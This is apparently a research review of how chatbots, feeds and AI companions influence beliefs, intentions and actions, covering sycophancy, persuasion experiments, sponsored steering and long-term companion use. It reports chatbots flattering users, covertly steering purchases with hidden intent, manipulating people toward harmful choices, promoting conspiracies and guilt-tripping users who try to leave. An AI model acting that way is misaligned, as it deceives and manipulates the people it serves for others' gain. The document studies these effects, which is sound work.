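People may choose a flattering chatbot even when they can compare it with other chatbots. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study in which 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked one to continue with. They picked the flattering one 54.6% of the time, well above the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

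But more flattery does not always attract more users. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary chatbot, which already favoured whatever the user was inclined to do, with one instructed to flatter more. Participants found the more flattering one less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. They also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery over time. These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, who compared a flattering model with one that did not flatter at all. Users seem to like some flattery but tire of more, which would give companies a reason to supply a moderate amount.

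People's ratings do not always teach models to flatter. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human judgements about which of several answers was better. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The preference was often strongest where the user was right. When users made mistaken moral claims, visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators recruited in five countries to represent diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Whether a model learns to flatter therefore depends a good deal on whose ratings its developers use.

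Personal information had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a user profile just before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. This is worrying because a system would need the same kind of profile to find the few users it could manipulate.

### A market for intentions

Companies may also pay to influence what people decide. In December 2024, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn of the University of Cambridge predicted that an "intention economy" would grow out of the present market for attention, in which advertisers pay to be seen. In an intention economy, companies would collect signs of what people plan to do, predict and steer those plans, and sell access to them, perhaps before people have made up their minds.

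Chaudhary and Penn, quoted on the Conversable Economist blog, describe an assistant that remembers its user felt overworked and offers to book a film they had discussed. Companies have bid for the chance to make this offer, and the assistant has tailored its wording to the user's age, vocabulary, politics and taste for flattery. Chaudhary and Penn add that language models can affect what people "want to want", a phrase they take from James Williams. If that is right, the market could influence people's desires about their own desires, which Frankfurt used to tell whether a motive is a person's own.

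As evidence, they collected statements by technology companies. In 2023, OpenAI asked for data "that expresses human intention" in any language, and a director at the online shopping company Shopify said that chatbots would explicitly get the user's intent. The head of the chip maker Nvidia has spoken of using language models to work out what people intend and desire. Meta published a dataset for understanding human intent in 2021, and in 2024 Apple gave app developers a way to suggest actions a user might take in future.

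These statements are good evidence that companies want to know what people intend, but little evidence that they want to change it. An assistant needs to know what its user wants even for ordinary tasks such as booking a restaurant table. Chaudhary and Penn themselves wrote that the intention economy was "more aspiration than reality". The economist who writes the Conversable Economist was only partly persuaded that it would be new, since Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* described the manipulation of people's wants in 1957.

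Parts of the market have since appeared. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. In February 2026, it started testing labelled advertisements on its free and cheapest paid plans, and promised that advertising would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Since December 2025, Meta has in many countries used people's conversations with its AI assistant to help choose the advertisements they see. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of advertising.

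A labelled advertisement below an answer is much like one beside a list of search results. Chaudhary and Penn's market would require that payments change the conversation itself, which could happen without anyone deciding to mislead users. Suppose an assistant's owner earns a 3% commission on sales. The owner earns $60 if a woman buys a $2,000 electric bicycle, and nothing if the assistant explains how to repair her old one. If the owner trains the assistant to increase revenue, answers that end in a purchase will become more common, although nobody told it to discourage repairs.

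The company also has a reason to hold back. If she pays 20 dollars a month for the assistant and cancels when she notices the bias, the lost fees offset the company's commission within three months. But this restrains the company only if she can notice the bias and has another assistant to switch to.

### The incentive favours whatever earns reward

None of this favours economic motives in particular. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, and a company can profit from tastes that have nothing to do with money. The compulsive videos in the example could be about cycling, chess or prayer. A companion chatbot trained to prolong conversations does best with users who want affection, and a political party would pay to make people angry or loyal. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that personalised systems might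 gradually move people's preferences in "commercially or politically valuable directions".

Even training a system to sell things gives it little incentive to make its users love profit, because a sale earns the same reward whatever the buyer's motive. A woman might buy an electric bicycle to impress her sister or to see the coast. For economic motives to dominate what people want, the system would need a narrower reward. For example, an employer might reward its software when staff came to value pay and output above everything else.

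The incentive fits functional capture better, because the company profits whatever the user's motive is. But the company's interests can conflict with the wider economy's. A woman who watches videos until two in the morning earns money for the platform, but she may turn down overtime, do her job badly the next day and have less to spend.

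## How far can a conversation with an AI move beliefs, intentions and actions?

A company can profit from changing what people want only if its systems can do so. Since 2024, researchers have tested this by instructing language models to change people's minds in conversation, then comparing those people with others who talked to a model about something unrelated. Most of these experiments measured beliefs, fewer measured what people said they would do, and fewer still measured what they did.

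### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) analysed results from 2,044 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Some discussed their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave them tailored evidence against it, while others talked to it about an unrelated subject. Belief fell by about 20% among those who discussed their theory, and the effect was still there two months later. Believers had seemed hard to persuade because, according to influential psychological accounts, conspiracy theories meet needs that evidence does not address. The journal *Science* later issued an expression of concern because the researchers had found inconsistencies in their dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The main result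 held in their corrected analysis.

The same method can also spread falsehoods. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had models argue either for or against it. The models could substantially raise average belief as well as lower it. Participants reported more trust in AI after a model had argued for the conspiracy. But a later correction reversed the increase in belief, and models told to use only accurate information were much worse at promoting conspiracies.

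### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the subject. It involved 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model. The final ratings of those the model tried to persuade were on average 9.4 points higher than those of a control group. Among people who had disagreed with the statement at the start, the difference was 15.2 points.

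The same average change can be spread across people in different ways. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

The researchers then varied the models and their instructions to find out what increased the effect.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
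| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models only) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Researchers estimate that the two versions of GPT-4o are about the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness probably comes from post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from large amounts of text. The difference is larger than the gain Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundred times as much computing power. People with little money can use post-training too. When the researchers used the second model to choose a small open model's replies, the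 small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o.

Personal information helped surprisingly little, and no method of using it added more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), a smaller American study, also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These findings weaken one part of the case for an intention economy, but personal information may still help a company find the people it can influence most easily, such as the gullible users in the earlier simulations.

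The amount of information mattered most for persuasion. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Models that tailored moral appeals to the listener's values, or that drew out the listener's experiences, were less persuasive than models with no particular strategy.

Much of this information was accurate, but the accurate share fell as persuasiveness rose. Overall, 81% of claims passed the fact-check. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% passed when the researchers told it to argue with facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a model with every advantage would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 if they had disagreed at the start, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false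 claims but was no more persuasive. Models may make false claims because they run out of good ones when they have to produce 25 in nine minutes.

### Compared with people who persuade for a living

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people who had a strong incentive to win. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, against 4.7 for ordinary members of the public. The models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

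The debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but this did not close the gap. The gap closed when the AI had to write about 50 words at a time and take a minute and a half over each reply, instead of its usual almost 300 words within a second. Its advantage therefore came mostly from speed and quantity. That is reassuring for anyone worried that AI has hidden psychological powers, but people may still struggle to check what it tells them.

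### Votes and other stated intentions

People can change their opinion about a policy without planning to act on it. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring intentions in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by asking people how they would vote. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved a little over two points towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. The shifts were around ten points in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections.

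Conversations with chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. *Studies: AI chatbots can influence voters* (The Star, 2025) reported that David Rand, one of the researchers, said about one in ten respondents in Canada and Poland switched. That figure is close to the differences between people whose chatbots supported opposing candidates, which are larger than the effect of a single chatbot. In Canada, the share who would vote for Mark Carney rose by 5.0 percentage points after a conversation with a chatbot that supported him. The share for Pierre Poilievre rose by 7.2 points after a conversation with a chatbot that supported him, but by only 2.5 if the chatbot had to avoid facts and evidence. In the United States, the corresponding changes were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

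The chatbots also made some people more likely to say they would vote at all, mainly people who supported the chatbot's candidate but had not been certain to vote. The experiment measured what people said they would do and did not check whether they voted.

### From intention to action

Changes in people's intentions only partly carry over into their behaviour. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that had strengthened people's intentions and then observed what they did. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour changed by 0.36, a little over half as much. If both follow a bell curve, the typical person in the treated group scored higher than 75% of the control group on intention, but higher than only 64% on behaviour.

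That fraction may not apply to AI, because a study of real petitions suggests that persuading people and getting them to act involve different processes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign petitions on subjects such as child poverty and the treatment of pigs on farms. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a control group that discussed a neutral topic, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

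The models and instructions that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign. It still raised signing by 16 points, while helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21 points. In the first experiment, participants also gave 4.9 percentage points more of a small bonus to the campaigning organisation.

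Most of the additional action came from people who had already supported the petition, while most of the change in opinion came from people who had not. If a woman who already dislikes how farm pigs are treated signs because a chatbot asked her to, the chatbot has helped her fill in what Bratman would call a very partial plan, but it hasn't given her a new purpose. A campaign would pay for that influence over behaviour, but it depends on motives the person already has.

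The effect on donations was larger. In the last experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and detected no effect from either conversation.

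### When the chatbot hides its aim

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether a chatbot could steer a purchase. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, hardly more than chance. With a chatbot that actively recommended them, 61.2% did. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced this to 55.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and few of them could tell which books it had promoted.

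Participants could then swap their book for one dollar, and more than 60% in every group did so. Salvi and colleagues point out that people who had been steered kept their books about as often as the others, so the chatbot seems to have produced real interest and not just compliance. After learning about the sponsorship, about 5% of participants switched from keeping the book to taking the money. Both results also fit the simpler explanation that most people hardly cared which book they got. A chatbot that can steer someone's choice of an 80-cent book might have much less influence on the purchase of a $2,000 electric bicycle, because the buyer has more reason to compare prices and ask a friend.

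Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether an AI assistant could move people towards harmful choices. They define persuasion as open guidance by argument, and manipulation as covert influence towards a hidden goal, often through a person's biases or emotional weaknesses. The 233 participants discussed imaginary problems with an assistant. Each problem had four possible solutions, one good and three harmful. In the financial problems, participants switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time when the assistant had a hidden goal, compared with 28% when it was neutral (36% in the paper's abstract). In emotional problems, such as a quarrel, the figures were about 42% and 13%.

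Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics in addition to a hidden goal made little difference to these rates, so a company would not need a team of psychologists to do harm. More than three-quarters of participants still called the manipulative assistants helpful. However, the participants had no money or friendships at stake, and the researchers did not check whether anyone still preferred the harmful option a week later.

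### What happens when the pushes repeat

A single conversation is a poor model of an assistant that someone uses for years. Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up depends on how much of each effect lasts. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect on American voters remained after the same period.

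Suppose a chatbot moves a man's opinion by 10 points once a month and 40% of any change survives until the next conversation. After the second conversation he is 10 + 4 = 14 points from where he started. After the third he is at 15.6, and after the fourth at 16.2. In general, if each push adds *P* points and a share *s* survives, the total approaches

*P* / (1 − *s*) = 10 / 0.6 ≈ 16.7.

He never moves more than about 17 points, however many years this continues, because at that point he forgets 10 points a month, as many as the chatbot adds. Just before each conversation, he is less than 7 points from his original view.

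More frequent conversations raise the ceiling, because less of their effect fades in between. The table changes only how often the conversations take place and keeps the rate of forgetting the same. The last column assumes that each conversation moves the man less as he nears the top of the 100-point scale. He starts at 50, and each conversation moves him a fifth of the remaining distance to 100.

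| Conversations per month | Ceiling if every push is 10 points | Ceiling if pushes get weaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 15 |
| 4 | 49 | 27 |
| 30 | 332 (off the scale) | 45 |

Growing trust could remove the ceiling. If the man's trust in the chatbot grew so that each monthly push was 5% stronger than the last, he would be almost 50 points from his starting point after two years and still moving. Control over his other sources of information would have a similar effect. Opinions may drift back partly because people encounter other arguments and other people. If the newspaper, the search engine and his colleagues' assistants all repeated the chatbot's case, much more than 40% of the shift might survive each month.

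A rival chatbot would limit how far his opinion moves. If it pushed just as hard in the other direction halfway through each month, his opinion would swing about 6 points to either side. If he had the conversation in only three months out of ten, his average position after a conversation would also be much closer to where he began. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that a chatbot persuades people less if they think it is politically biased.

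The rate of forgetting is not constant. When the researchers who had tested the debaters contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14% of the original. At a constant 40% a month, almost nothing would have remained after ten months. Most of the effect seems to fade quickly, while a small part lasts. If that part never faded and every conversation had the same lasting effect as the first, the man would gain 1.4 lasting points a month and exceed the 17-point ceiling within a year. But the tenth repetition of an argument probably has less lasting effect than the first.

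### Eight weeks of ordinary use

The best test of repeated AI persuasion so far is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation, the assistant began arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. Other users kept an unmodified assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end of the experiment.

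Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100, while a single open conversation changed them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 12 points.

The covert version mostly failed because the assistant seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances, 40% of the users in that group never saw basic income mentioned. When the assistant did bring it up, it wrote about 54 words on it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. Users whose earlier conversations suggested there would be more chances to raise the topic had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few, but their opinions changed no more, and weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect.

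The covert group also found the assistant slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it. A company whose assistant argued harder would presumably lose more customers. But the researchers had deliberately kept the assistant restrained, and they changed only its instructions. A company might do better if it retrained its model to persuade or had it rely on biased sources. The experiment also provides little evidence about subjects that people do raise every day, such as what to buy or how to deal with a partner.

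### Larger than advertising, in favourable conditions

Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point. A few minutes with a chatbot changed stated votes by about two points in the United States and by five or more in Canada. Elections are often decided by smaller margins, and a chatbot can hold millions of conversations at once. Participants in the 2025 British experiments could have left after two exchanges and still been paid, but they stayed for seven on average, which suggests that at least some found the conversations interesting.

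But researchers paid participants to take part in these conversations, while an advertisement has to reach people who are busy with other things. Participants in the voting experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted. Outside such studies, few people ask an AI how to vote. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic from September 2026 in which about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

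Both readings can be true, because a model can be extremely persuasive when a person discusses one subject with it and still have little effect on a population that rarely does so. The small effect on the population matters more at present for the claim of total capture, though it could change faster than human psychology. Users were protected from the covert assistant because it had few chances to influence them, and that protection will largely disappear if people come to discuss most decisions with an assistant.

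### Why being convinced is different from being captured

Even a much larger effect would not amount to capture if it came from giving people reasons they could weigh and later reject. The researchers chose which side the chatbots argued, so the chatbots served an outside purpose, but they persuaded mainly by making claims that a listener could consider, doubt and look up. A man who gives up a conspiracy theory because his questions were answered has used his judgement, and he may have more control over his beliefs than before.

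The inaccurate claims make this less comfortable. In the study with the debaters, how much people thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. Rand said in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can also mislead if they leave out the other side. A person who faces 37 claims in a quarter of an hour cannot check them all, so she may be thinking carefully about false or misleading claims. But this is deception, and like Iago's hold on Othello, it ends when the victim learns the truth. The participants whom a model had talked into a conspiracy theory changed their minds again when they received a correction.

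That protection depends on the correction reaching people. Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that the better argument can prevail only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. If a single system supplied a person with claims, the checks on those claims and the opinions of everyone she trusts, she could reason well and still never find a reason to change her mind. Persuasion would then come close to failing the test of revision, even though no individual conversation had bypassed her judgement.

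None of these experiments moved people towards technological or economic motives as such. The covert shopping assistant served a sponsor, but its users still wanted something good to read. The conversations about Save the Children persuaded people to donate money they could have kept.

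## What do feeds, assistants and companions do to people over weeks and months?

The covert assistant that argued about basic income barely changed its users' views over several weeks. If capture happens, it will more likely come from years of using systems that people open every day for their own reasons. Few studies follow people for that long. Most of the best ones last between a week and a year. Some measure only how people spend their attention, while others measure what people believe, like, intend or can do unaided.

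### Switching a feed's algorithm off and on

Facebook and Instagram normally use an algorithm to choose and order the posts in a user's feed. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 US election that moved some consenting users to a feed showing the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or other important political attitudes.

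An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that turning on an algorithmic feed has different effects from turning one off. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand. The table gives the results, in per cent, for people who kept their old feed and people who switched.

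| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

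People who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of views on policy and current events. That would take a typical user from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts from conservative activists, and some users new to it began to follow them. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so a user who turns the algorithm off still sees posts from accounts she followed because of it. If that is right, the Facebook and Instagram experiment could not have detected the algorithm's earlier influence, because its participants had been building their follow lists for years.

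There are other possible reasons for the difference. X had a different owner and different content, and people who choose a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics but could not rule out differences in personality. They inferred that the algorithm's influence lasts by comparing two groups, not by switching it on and then off for the same people.

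Neither experiment changed how people felt about the opposing party. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did change this by moving hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in people's X feeds, as reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. Their experiment included 1,256 Americans in the summer of 2024, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. Over ten days, feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Switching between two whole feeds changes many kinds of post at once, and some of their effects may cancel out.

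The X results suggest that a feed's effect levels off. After seven weeks, the newcomers' answers were already close to those of people who had been using the algorithm all along. If its influence grew steadily, the long-time users' answers should have been much further from the newcomers'. This is weak evidence, because the two groups differed in other ways. Part of the lasting effect also seems to come from the list of accounts a user follows, which she can edit in a few minutes.

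### Using an app more than one wants to

The time people spend on an app is a poor guide to what they want, because they may wish they spent less. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers looked for habit, where use today leads to more use later, and for a lack of self-control, where people plan to use an app less and then fail.

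For three weeks, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. About a fifth of the reduction remained, which is evidence that social media use is habit-forming.

Other participants could set daily limits on their own phone use. Nobody paid them to, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks, which suggests they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to without it.

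Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that lack of self-control, made worse by habit, caused 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The amount was under 10 minutes for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The experiment took place before short videos became so common, and the participants were not typical of American adults.

People who lose 48 minutes a day in this way resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because the apps hold their attention without having changed their view of how they should spend it. This falls short of psychological capture, since they can still judge the habit, and many acted on that judgement when they had a tool for it. But the limits saved less than half of the 48 minutes, even though the researchers guided people through setting them, and the researchers think the tool would have worked less well without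 that help. People's ability to change a habit therefore depends partly on the tools their phone gives them.

### A month of talking to a chatbot

In one of the first long trials of chatbots, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

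By the end, participants were slightly less lonely but spent slightly less time with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, but participants chose how long to talk, and lonely people may talk more. The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small and mixed. At the same level of use, people given personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent on the chatbot.

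The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the researchers asked for, and this hardly changed during the month. So daily use did not make most people want to use it more.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found a more worrying pattern by varying how much a chatbot sought a relationship. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations, to make the chatbot warmer or colder in small steps. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

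At first, people found the warmer versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. Yet people who had talked to warmer versions scored about 6 points higher on both sadness when conversations ended and intention to seek AI companionship in future. They wanted the chatbot more while its appeal was fading, as can happen with gambling. The effect was strongest for moderately warm versions, since people found the warmest one off-putting. Talking to warmer versions for a month had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

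Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They expect one more person to show this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the warm version discusses emotional subjects and the cold one discusses politics.

This is some of the best evidence that using AI can change an intention, not just an opinion. But the intention was to seek companionship, a social motive rather than an economic one. It was also measured at the end of the month, so the results do not show whether the attachment lasted. A separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once showed no effect of its warmth on this intention a month later.

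*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The paper also describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which used emotional pressure, such as guilt, when a user tried to say goodbye. These messages kept people talking for longer. People may therefore find a companion chatbot harder to leave as a product than in a trial.

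### A year with a companion

Most year-long studies so far have observed people without assigning them a chatbot. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to continue, and later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Those who remained heavily engaged reported lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people.

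Heavier use was only weakly linked to lower wellbeing through less time with other people. A person one standard deviation above average in intensity of use was 0.17 standard deviations below average in time spent with others, and each additional standard deviation of that time went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a difference in wellbeing of only about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured chatbot use and time with others in the same later survey, so people may have turned to the chatbot because they had little company. And 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI altogether, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that companions generally keep their users.

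*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, and its exploratory analysis found some evidence in both directions. Increases in social chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that companions can reduce loneliness over shorter periods. These results are compatible, since a companion can relieve loneliness for an evening and still take up time that a person might have spent making friends.

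### Users who are still growing up

A survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that about three-quarters of American teenagers had used AI companions, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. But the month-long experiments by Kirk and Fang had only or mainly adult participants, and Allcott and colleagues studied only adults. Their main results were similar for participants under 30, but those participants were 24 on average, still much older than thirteen.

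There is more evidence about teenagers and social media. In 2022, Amy Orben and colleagues analysed surveys of 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21. Girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 or 15, and both sexes at 19 reported lower satisfaction with life a year after using social media more than was usual for them. Lower satisfaction also predicted more use, so the study doesn't show which caused which, but it suggests that sensitivity to social media changes with age.

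Any test of capture is also harder to apply to children. An adult can compare what she wants now with what she wanted before she had the app, but a boy who has talked to an AI companion since he was nine has few earlier preferences to compare with, and he may never have decided for himself how much time a friendship deserves.

### What people hand over to an assistant

Logs of real conversations show what people ask for when no experimenter has set them a task. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Claude models to classify the conversations, and more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's rating on a four-level scale. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic.

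The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone. In reality distortion, the assistant encourages false beliefs, for example by agreeing with a user that his colleagues are spying on him. In value judgement distortion, the user lets the assistant decide what is right or who is a good person. In action distortion, the user lets it make personal decisions or write personal messages. Of the three, value judgement distortion is most closely related to motives, and action distortion to intentions.

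Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those on software. At 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for reality distortion alone.

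In some of the most striking cases, people asked the assistant to write their romantic messages word for word and tell them what time to send them. Some who sent these messages later regretted it and wrote things like "it wasn't me". Signs that a user had taken a distorted action appeared in 0.018% of conversations, and signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%. Both figures are probably underestimates, because people don't always return to tell the assistant what happened.

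Users tended to like these conversations. In a separate sample of conversations that people had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs of a distorted action received a smaller share, partly because regret was one of the signs. The man who now believes his colleagues are spying on him has no reason to complain, unlike a woman who regrets a message because she has recovered her own judgement, even if too late to save the relationship.

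Between late 2024 and late 2025, moderate and severe cases also became more common in the conversations that users rated. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. More vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude.

Few of these cases would meet the definition of capture. The users usually asked for direction, and it is hard to see how a particular break-up message would serve an outsider's purpose. The researchers also saw each conversation on its own, so when someone asked whether to shower or eat first, they could not tell if that person was having one bad morning or had lived like that for a year.

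### Writing and learning with an assistant

An assistant can also influence people's opinions while they think they are only writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and this affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

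*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar result from two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it did not reduce its effect. Such influence comes closer to bypassing reflection than an open argument does. But the researchers measured attitudes right after the task, so the results don't show whether the new opinions would last or hold up in discussion with other people.

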